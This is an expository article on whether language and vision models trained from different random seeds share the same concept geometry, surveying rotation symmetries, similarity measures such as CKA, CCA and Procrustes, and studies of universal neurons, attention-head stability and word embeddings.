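# Consistency of concept geometry across random seeds and training runs

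## Random seeds, concept directions and what can be compared between two training runs

Language models represent words as lists of numbers, or vectors. Two words' vectors can be close together or far apart, and the step from one to the other has a length and a direction. In many models the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", a pattern made familiar by word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors from text. Researchers have since found directions for many other concepts inside large language models, and they use them to detect what a model is processing and to change what it writes. Much of that work examines a single trained model. But training involves chance, so a second run with the same architecture and text produces different numbers in every vector. The directions and parallel steps may still be the same in both runs, but that is a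 separate question.

### The parts of a language model

A transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. Layers of computation then use these vectors to predict the next token. The model's activations are the numbers these layers compute for a given input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

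At each token position runs one vector that every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step has added its part. The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and projects the result back into the stream. Word2vec has none of this machinery: it gives each word one vector, whatever the sentence.

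A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions that combine many neurons. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to approximate an activation vector $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes coefficients $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a candidate feature. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that $\hat h$ captures. It is negative when $\hat h$ is less accurate than the mean activation.

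An SAE has its own training run and seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, across several base models, layers and dictionary sizes, a substantial part of the dictionary recurs when the SAE seed changes and another part does not. A difference between the SAEs of two language models may therefore come from the language models or from the SAEs.

### What a seed fixes

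A random seed is the number a training program uses to generate its random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the training data. Changing only the seed leaves the architecture, corpus and settings such as the learning rate the same.

Many studies change the starting weights and the data order at once. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the data. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order, producing sequences that no other seed contains. A difference between two such runs could come from either the weights or the data. To separate these effects, van der Wal and colleagues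 also released six runs at 160 million parameters, three that vary only the data and three that vary only the starting weights.

In some studies, models with "different seeds" share most of their training. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examines, among other models, 100 copies of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. All 100 began from one pretrained network, and only the last, short stage of their training used different seeds. Because they started that stage with identical coordinates, agreement among them is weak evidence about models trained from scratch.

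### Concept directions and parallelism

A concept direction is a vector in the model's internal space along which one concept varies. The simplest recipe is to average the activations for inputs with the concept, average those for inputs without it, and subtract. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, illustrate it with images that vary in shape and colour. Let $\mu$ stand for the average activation of a class. Shape then has one direction among red objects and another among blue ones:

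$$u_{\text{red}} = \mu_{\text{red square}} - \mu_{\text{red circle}}, \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = \mu_{\text{blue square}} - \mu_{\text{blue circle}}.$$

Parallelism is the cosine similarity between the two,

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point exactly the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. In the word example the concept is gender and the two contexts are commoners and royalty, so $\alpha$ compares woman − man with queen − king.

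The other common method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$, and use the fitted $w$ as the concept direction. The two methods can give different directions on the same data, because a fitted probe may tilt away from directions in which activations within each class vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Parallelism matters in practice because it governs whether a probe fitted in one context works in another. Suppose someone uses $u_{\text{red}}$ to tell squares from circles among blue objects. Under mild assumptions, Yang and colleagues show that the error rate is approximately

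$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma_{\text{blue}}}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_{\text{blue}}$ is the spread of the blue activations along the probe. If the blue classes lie four such spreads apart, perfect parallelism gives an error of about 2%. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the error is 16%, and at $\alpha = 0$ the probe does no better than a coin toss.

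With more than two contexts, parallelism can be measured as the average cosine between the difference vectors from each context. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used a task in which each contrast between two rules occurred in 16 contexts, giving 16 difference vectors. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times to estimate the scores expected by chance. In human brain scans, the regions that passed this test had average scores between 0.15 and 0.29, depending on the kind of rule, so parallelism can be far below 1 and still well above chance. In a space of 512 dimensions, the width of a small language model, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

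A direction that passes such tests may not fully represent the concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal, and that some concepts are not represented by a single direction.

### Why raw coordinates cannot be compared

In a toy example, model A represents four words as vectors with two coordinates. Model B has the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, which sends each point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$.

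| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| woman | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| king | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| queen | (5, 4) | (−4, 5) |

In model A, the female words average (3, 3.5) and the male words average (2.5, 1.5). Subtracting the male average from the female average gives the gender direction (0.5, 2). The same subtraction in model B gives (−2, 0.5). The dot product of the two directions is −1 + 1 = 0, so their cosine is also 0, and they look unrelated when compared by raw coordinates.

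However, all the distances and angles within model A match those within model B. The step from man to woman is (0, 2) in A and (−2, 0) in B, and the step from king to queen is (1, 2) in A and (−2, 1) in B, but the parallelism of the two steps is $4/(2\sqrt5) \approx 0.89$ in both models. Man and king are also $\sqrt{10}$ apart in both. "Concept geometry" refers to these angles, distances and parallel relations among concept directions, independent of the coordinate system.

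Real models have the same freedom. Suppose the residual stream is a row vector $h$, which the next component multiplies by a weight matrix $W$. If $h$ is replaced by $hQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and $W$ by $Q^{\mathsf T}W$, the product is unchanged, because $hQQ^{\mathsf T}W = hW$. With a matching change to every component that writes to the stream, the rotated model gives the same output for every input. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists this among the symmetries of a small transformer, along with renumbering the attention heads and the neurons. The rotation symmetry holds once the learned per-coordinate scales in the model's normalisation steps have been merged into the neighbouring weights.

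A rotation would be harmless, but that does not prove that training produces one. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect it. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian draws, then gradient descent on rotated activations follows the same distribution of training paths as on the originals. Training therefore favours no particular coordinate frame, and two seeds should be expected to end up in different ones. The argument is only approximate for the optimisers that most language models use, such as Adam, because these rescale each coordinate separately.

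In high dimensions, a randomly rotated copy of a direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the original. The gender directions of two separately trained models would therefore have a cosine near 0 whether the models' concept geometry was identical up to rotation or had nothing in common.

The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation that mixed neurons would change what the network computes. Barez and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. Neurons can still change places between runs without affecting the output, so neuron 1,204 in one run may well correspond to neuron 87 in another. Output coordinates cannot be reordered, because each belongs to a fixed token of the vocabulary, so outputs can be compared directly. However, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) caution in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that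 two models with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar activations.

### Grades of agreement

Whether two runs agree depends on which differences one is prepared to ignore. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of activations from two models, with one row for each of $n$ words or sentences and one column for each of $d$ coordinates. Klabunde and colleagues sort the possible relations between such tables by the transformation that carries one into the other. Ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, the grades that matter here are these:

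| Grade | Relation | What survives | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same coordinates | $Y = X$ | Everything | Nothing |
| Same up to reordering of neurons | $Y = XP$, $P$ a permutation | Each neuron's behaviour; all distances and angles | The numbering of neurons |
| Same up to rotation | $Y = XQ$, $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$ | All distances, angles and parallelism scores | Individual neurons |
| Same up to an invertible linear map | $Y = XA$, $A$ invertible | Whatever a linear probe can read out; exactly parallel steps | Distances and angles |
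| Same neighbours only | No map required | Which items lie closest to each item | Distances, directions, parallel steps |

(Rotation here includes reflection, as is usual in this literature.)

Neither of the bottom two rows implies the other. In the four-word example, stretching model A's second coordinate tenfold is an invertible linear map, so a linear probe can still read out everything it could before. But the stretch changes the neighbours. Man's nearest neighbour was woman, at a distance of 2, and afterwards woman is 20 away while king is only about 10.4 away. Two models can also share all their neighbours without any linear map between them.

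A rotation preserves all distances, and therefore nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that if two representations agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances. This implies that they agree on how each item ranks the others by closeness, and so on each item's set of nearest neighbours. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, a nonlinear change that alters every distance but keeps their order preserves all neighbours, but may not preserve parallel steps.

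Researchers disagree about whether two neural networks should count as the same only when their activations differ by a rotation, or when they differ by any invertible linear map. The argument for the looser standard is that the next layer can undo any such map. If the activations change from $X$ to $XA$, changing the weights from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$ restores the output. Kornblith and colleagues reply that stretching the activations still affects training, even if the next layer can compensate for it in the finished network, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also found that image networks trained from different starting weights have similar leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, so the runs seem to share the relative scale of directions, which the looser standard ignores. The choice matters for concept geometry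 because an invertible linear map can turn nearly parallel steps into badly misaligned ones, so a parallelism of 0.6 means the same thing in two models only if rotation is the standard.

### Formulas for measuring agreement

Four measures are common in studies of repeated training runs. For the first three, each column of $X$ and $Y$ has had its mean subtracted.

The Procrustes rotation is the rotation that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to its matched set:

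$$\min_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_*.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of singular values. The best $Q$ is $UV^{\mathsf T}$, where $X^{\mathsf T}Y = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ is the singular value decomposition. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the fit, and it ignores only rotation and a shift of all the vectors together. Analysts usually scale both tables to unit size first, so that the squared distance ranges from 0 to 2. In the four-word example it is exactly 0. Procrustes is the only one of the four that also gives a usable map, so one can map a concept direction from one model into the other and take the cosine there. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so a fit on a few hundred words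 will partly fit noise, and a fair test uses words left out of the fit.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, avoids fitting a map. It compares the table of dot products between all pairs of items in one model with the same table in the other. In its linear form this reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

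a score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and overall scale.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for a weighted sum of columns in each table such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\,b_i} \operatorname{corr}(Xa_i,\,Yb_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i.$$

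The average $\bar\rho$ does not change under any invertible linear map, including stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that, as a result, all full-rank tables receive the same score once the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items. Comparing two 768-dimensional models on 500 words by CCA would therefore show perfect agreement whatever the models had learned. The variant SVCCA drops the low-variance directions before the comparison, and PWCCA, another variant, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

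CKA and CCA can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. Suppose two models each vary in just two directions, one with 100 times the variance of the other, and they agree perfectly on the large direction and not at all on the small one. CKA is then 0.9999 and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.02, both close to perfect agreement, because each measure weights a direction by its variance. The mean canonical correlation is only 0.5, because CCA counts both directions equally. If gender lay along the small direction, the two models would not agree on gender at all, and CKA would barely reflect this. Ding and colleagues found that these measures also disagree on BERT models that differ only in their seed.

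Neighbour overlap uses no algebra of this kind. For each item $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and compute the shared fraction:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

It ignores rotation and scale, the order of the neighbours, and everything beyond the $k$-th. Unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance. Some studies divide by the union of the two lists instead (the Jaccard similarity), which gives lower scores for the same data. Five shared neighbours out of ten score 0.5 by the formula above and 0.33 by Jaccard. Shi and colleagues show that adding items to the test set with $k$ held fixed brings the $k$-th neighbour closer, so the measure compares the models at finer distances and the score can fall even though the models have not changed.

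None of the four methods measures parallelism. CKA can be high across thousands of ordinary words even when the gender steps point in inconsistent directions. Two models can also each have perfectly parallel gender steps but place gender at quite different angles to other concepts, such as royalty. A direct test is to compute the cosines among concept directions within each model and compare the two sets. The models don't need to be aligned first, because rotation doesn't change those cosines.

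### The universality claim

Universality is the broader claim that separately trained models learn the same features or mechanisms. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They judge the evidence for the weak form to be better, since similar attention patterns and circuits (groups of components that jointly produce a behaviour) recur across models. The evidence for the strong form rests mostly on similarity measures like those above, and recent studies have found it fragile.

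Even the strong claim is incomplete until someone specifies what kind of agreement it means. If it means "same coordinates", it is plainly false for the residual stream. McCann restates it as sameness up to rotation, which is much more useful if it holds. A researcher could then take an SAE dictionary or a steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept) from one model and apply it in another after a single matrix multiplication. Agreement up to an invertible linear map would be weaker, because it need not preserve the angles between features. Agreement on neighbours alone would not provide a way to move a vector between models.

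Interpretability research assumes some consistency across training runs whenever it draws a general conclusion from one network. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit that seems to show how the disease works is specific to one training run if retraining from other starting weights yields a different circuit. Similarly, a safety monitor built on a "deception" direction in one model would have to be rebuilt and revalidated for each retrained version unless the direction can be carried over.

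Testing any of this requires several training runs of the same model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models come without alternative seeds, but suggests the Pythia and OLMo 2 families to researchers who want to study the question. The main obstacle is the computing power required. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for lack of it, and they note that the ten 7-billion-parameter models that another group trained with different seeds in 2024 had not been released.

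## Neurons and subspaces in image networks and GPT-2 trained from several seeds

Early comparisons of separately trained networks used image classifiers and looked at single neurons rather than directions. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Each copy started from different random weights and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four were almost equally accurate, labelling between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks had also learned the same features, which they called convergent learning.

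### Matching the neurons of two image networks

The networks have five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Each neuron in these layers applies one small learned filter at every position of the image. Li and colleagues recorded every neuron's activations over the validation set and correlated them with the activations of every neuron in the same layer of another network.

They tried two rules for one-to-one matching. The looser rule pairs each neuron with its most correlated partner, even if several neurons share that partner. The stricter rule gives every neuron its own partner, using an algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total correlation. Both rules chose the same partner for most of the well-matched neurons. Where the choices differed, the stricter rule's pairs were often much less correlated, perhaps because the networks devote different numbers of neurons to the same thing.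 If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, the sixth filter ends up with an almost unrelated partner.

In conv1 the best correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, and 17% of the neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 92% in conv4. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

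One-to-many matching allows several neurons in one network to predict a single neuron in the other. With $X$ and $Y$ as the two tables of activations, the method (known as LASSO) looks for a weight matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|.$$

The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer neurons in each prediction. In conv1, predictions that used an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 with no penalty. In conv2, predictions that used an average of 2.5 of the 256 neurons were nearly as accurate as those that used the whole layer. Many neurons with no one-to-one match therefore corresponded to a small group of neurons.

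| Layer | Neurons | Share with no partner above 0.5 | Prediction error with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

The heaviest penalty, which pushes almost all the weights to zero, gives a baseline error of about 0.5 in every layer. Without a penalty, the predictions for conv4 and conv5 were barely better than that. Li and colleagues could not explain these poor predictions, which are only weak evidence that the deeper layers have little in common. A light penalty lowered the error in conv4 from 0.478 to 0.423, so the unpenalised fit had not found the best linear map.

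For many-to-many matching, Li and colleagues put all the neurons of both networks into one graph and linked pairs whose correlation exceeded a threshold. They then used spectral clustering to divide the graph into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to place each neuron in a low-dimensional space, then groups neurons that lie close together. It does not give a percentage of matched neurons. One group in conv2 contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. Other groups contained neurons from only one network.

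Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual axes within them. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some group of vectors, so four neurons in one network and three in another can span the same subspace. Their evidence is good for the first two layers but weak for the others.

### Low agreement between subspaces, and a doubt about the measure

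Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these techniques with a single definition. They write a neuron's activations on $d$ inputs as a vector $z$ with $d$ entries. A group of neurons $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x,\ \mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big) \le \epsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

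and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Here $\mathrm{span}(z_Y)$ is the subspace that the group $Y$ covers. The reasoning is that the next layer receives only weighted sums of neurons, so two groups that cover the same subspace can pass on the same information.

One algorithm finds the largest match in a layer, called the maximum match. It starts with all the neurons of both networks, removes any that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reproduce within the tolerance, and repeats until there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain. A second algorithm looks for simple matches, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones. Many simple matches of one neuron each would mean that the networks correspond neuron by neuron.

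Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each experiment, using VGG and ResNet designs and images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Most convolutional layers had very low scores, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks sharing the same images and labels, respectively. Even those layers had very few small simple matches.

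Wang and colleagues were not sure whether the networks really differ or subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. There are three reasons to suspect the measure. First, matching is all-or-nothing. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the other network must account for 75% of a neuron's squared activation, and a neuron at 70% counts as wholly unmatched. Second, each removal shrinks the subspace available to the other side, so one failure can cause more. Third, a neuron that hardly varies counts as much as one that dominates the layer. A near-zero score is therefore compatible with the later finding by Kornblith and colleagues that image networks with different starting weights have similar leading principal components.

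Model stitching showed much more consistency between networks. It feeds the output of one network's early layers through a small trained connecting layer into another network's later layers, and measures how much accuracy drops. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 networks differing only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with minimal loss, which means that, with the connecting layer, the later layers of one network can use what the early layers of another compute.

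But the connecting layer may do more than translate. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could still reach high accuracy when the stitch fed activations from a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the connecting layer finds activations that differ from those the receiving layer normally gets but lead to similar answers. If so, successful stitching shows only that the information is usable, and does not show that its geometry is the same. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, an audit of dozens of vision models, criticises research in this area for typically relying on a handful of models and a single measure. Subspace matching and stitching give conflicting results, which shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

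### Whether individual axes matter, and whether two runs share them

If networks share subspaces but not axes, the axes may be arbitrary. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, ask separately whether a basis is privileged, meaning that its individual axes matter to the network's computation, and whether it is convergent, meaning that separate training runs arrive at the same one.

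To test for a privileged basis, the researchers took a small convolutional network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. In a purely linear network, the next layer could undo the rotation. Here retraining could not undo it, and the error grew as the procedure moved deeper. The rotated layers were about as useful as untrained layers with random weights. The axes of a trained network therefore matter, although this result does not rule out other sets of axes that would work equally well.

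Networks can evidently learn the same task with different sets of neurons. To test for a convergent basis, Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights, reordered the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the correlation between the matched neurons. The correlation hardly changed as the width of a ResNet increased up to 32 times, although very wide networks might be expected to agree because they have room for every useful feature. Except at the narrowest widths, pairs of trained networks matched less well than pairs of untrained ones.

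Researchers can renumber the neurons of one wide network to match another's, average the two networks' weights, and get a network that still works well. This success overstates how similar the neurons are, because wide networks seem to tolerate noise better than narrow ones. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also did less harm in wider networks when they skipped the renumbering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

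Brown and colleagues found a way to align the axes. They trained one network, copied its first few layers into a second, froze those layers, and trained the rest from new random weights. Freezing two blocks of layers was enough to raise the correlation substantially in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The later layers apparently adapt to the axes set by the early layers.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

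In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) extended the search for matching neurons to language models. They studied replicas of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, in two sizes with five seeds each. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and for every MLP neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four models of the same size.

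The medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 such neurons, so even a neuron without a true counterpart will find some candidate that correlates with it to a degree. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared each neuron with a rotated baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, and searched again among the resulting mixtures of neurons. A rotated layer contains the same information as the original, but its axes are arbitrary. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

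$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a rotated one. If a neuron's best match averages 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among rotated ones, its excess correlation is 0.6.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge has no principled basis. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in medium GPT-2 (1.27%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close in size to small GPT-2 but has less than a third of its share of universal neurons.

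The neurons that passed were much easier to interpret than most. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The other neurons' activations look more like a bell curve. The most common type of universal neuron responds to a particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that responds mainly to that letter. Others track the previous token, the position in the text, or a topic such as places in Canada. A neuron that had a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them.

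In all five medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens become common about halfway through the layers. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such a set outnumber them. Neurons with similar functions can evidently appear at the same depth in two runs even when few individual neurons correspond.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined when these neurons appear. They used five small GPT-2 models, saved a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through training, and a sample of 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because Nandan and colleagues compared the models two at a time, so a neuron can count as universal relative to one model but not another. The share also depends on the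 threshold, and at the last checkpoint it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers. The middle layers were less stable. Which neurons match across runs seems to be largely determined after a quarter of training.

Nandan and colleagues also set the output of universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons made little difference. If "all" means the remaining 94% or so of the MLP neurons, this is hard to believe, because GPT-2 would have almost no MLP neurons left. The finding that universal neurons matter is plausible, but testing whether they matter more than non-universal ones requires removing equal numbers of each.

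### Attention heads and the residual stream

Attention heads are easier to compare across runs than neurons. For a given text, a head produces a table of how much each token attends to each earlier one, and the rows and columns refer to the same tokens in every model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* uses these tables to compare 26 model designs with 2 to 12 layers. Each design had 50 training runs, except the two 12-layer ones, which had 5 each. A head's stability is the cosine similarity between its tables and those of the best-matching head in the same layer of another run, averaged over 100 prompts and then over all other runs.

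Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again. The drop was larger in models with more layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Li and colleagues also found that unmatched neurons were most common past the middle of the network, but convolutional filters and attention heads are too different for this similarity to be more than suggestive.

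Attention values are never negative, so even unrelated heads can have a fairly high cosine. A stability of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of a head's behaviour is the same. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is identical in every head, and the next few rows have little room to vary. This may partly explain why stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Scores from long prompts are probably more informative.

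The training method had a large effect on how stable heads were across seeds. Replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) separately from the gradient step, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and barely changed prediction quality. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. A measurement of variation between seeds under one training method may therefore not apply to another.

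The residual stream consistently scored as more stable than the attention heads that write to it, which is encouraging for concept directions because researchers usually measure them in the residual stream. But the heads were compared by cosine between attention tables and the residual stream by CKA between activations, and the two scores have different scales and chance levels. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 therefore don't strictly show that the residual stream is more stable, let alone by how much.

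CKA can also be high when two models represent individual inputs differently. *Dogs aren't Cars* shows for vision models that when the test images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two models separate the categories in the same way, and captures little about individual images. The 100 prompts in the attention-head study were deliberately varied, including recipes, dialogue, legal clauses and fragments of code. Two models could score high because both separate code from recipes, even if they represent finer distinctions differently, such as the one between "king" and "queen".

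### Why unmatched neurons can still carry matching concept directions

Suppose model A has a single neuron that tracks gender, while model B spreads the same signal equally over 25 uncorrelated neurons. Each of the 25 correlates with A's neuron at only $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, so A's neuron would count as having no counterpart under one-to-one matching. But the sum of the 25 neurons reproduces the signal exactly, so a linear probe would read gender equally well from both models.

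Excess correlation is even more specific to neurons, because it subtracts the correlation found in the rotated baseline. It measures how much more two models agree along their neuron axes than along arbitrary ones. If two models had identical activations up to a random rotation, their excess correlation would be about zero, even though their concept geometry was the same. The finding that only 1 to 5% of neurons are universal is therefore good evidence against studying GPT-2 one neuron at a time, but it is very little evidence about whether directions are consistent across seeds.

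In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of mapping the representations of one Pythia-160M model onto those of another trained separately. They measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the representations' overall spread. Renumbering the axes left an error of 0.219. A rotation and change of scale reduced it to 0.150, and an unrestricted linear map reduced it to 0.131.

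The errors had to fall in this order because each kind of map includes the one before it. Allowing a rotation removed almost a third of the error, so a good part of the apparent disagreement was only a difference in axes. Allowing any linear map helped much less. But an error of 0.150 is not negligible, and because it is an average over all activations, agreement could be good on some concepts and poor on others.

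Matching neurons would not guarantee matching geometry either. The correlations that Gurnee and colleagues computed depend on when a neuron is active, but what the neuron adds to the residual stream also depends on a separate set of weights, its output vector. Two models could each have one neuron for places in Canada and another for places in Japan, with each neuron active on the same tokens in both models. The two neurons' output vectors could still be nearly parallel in one model and perpendicular in the other.

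## Word embeddings retrained on the same text

Word vectors are easier to compare across runs than neurons, because each vector belongs to a known word. Training also takes little enough compute to repeat many times. For the master's thesis *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained more than 10,000 sets of vectors on Wikipedia text in seven languages.

### How word2vec and GloVe learn vectors

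The skip-gram version of word2vec keeps two vectors for each word: an input vector $v$ for when the word is the current one, and an output vector $u$ for when it appears near another word. The program reads through the text. For each word $w$ and each word $c$ within a few places of it, the program adjusts the vectors to raise

$$\log\sigma(u_c\cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-u_{n_i}\cdot v_w),$$

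where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $n_1,\dots,n_k$ are "noise" words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The expression rises when $w$ has a larger dot product with its real neighbour and smaller ones with the noise words. Words that occur in similar surroundings therefore end up with similar input vectors. The program discards the output vectors at the end.

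GloVe, a method from 2014, begins by counting $X_{ij}$, the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$ in the whole corpus. It then looks for vectors and per-word constants that satisfy

$$v_i\cdot u_j + b_i + b'_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

as closely as possible, with less weight on pairs that rarely occur together. A word's final vector is $v_i + u_i$.

Word2vec and GloVe both start from random vectors. Word2vec also samples its noise words at random, randomly skips some occurrences of very common words, and updates its vectors as it goes through the text, so document order affects the result. GloVe's co-occurrence counts don't depend on document order, but its training program shuffles them before fitting. Both objectives depend on the vectors only through dot products between input and output vectors, so each run can settle in its own orientation, as with the residual stream.

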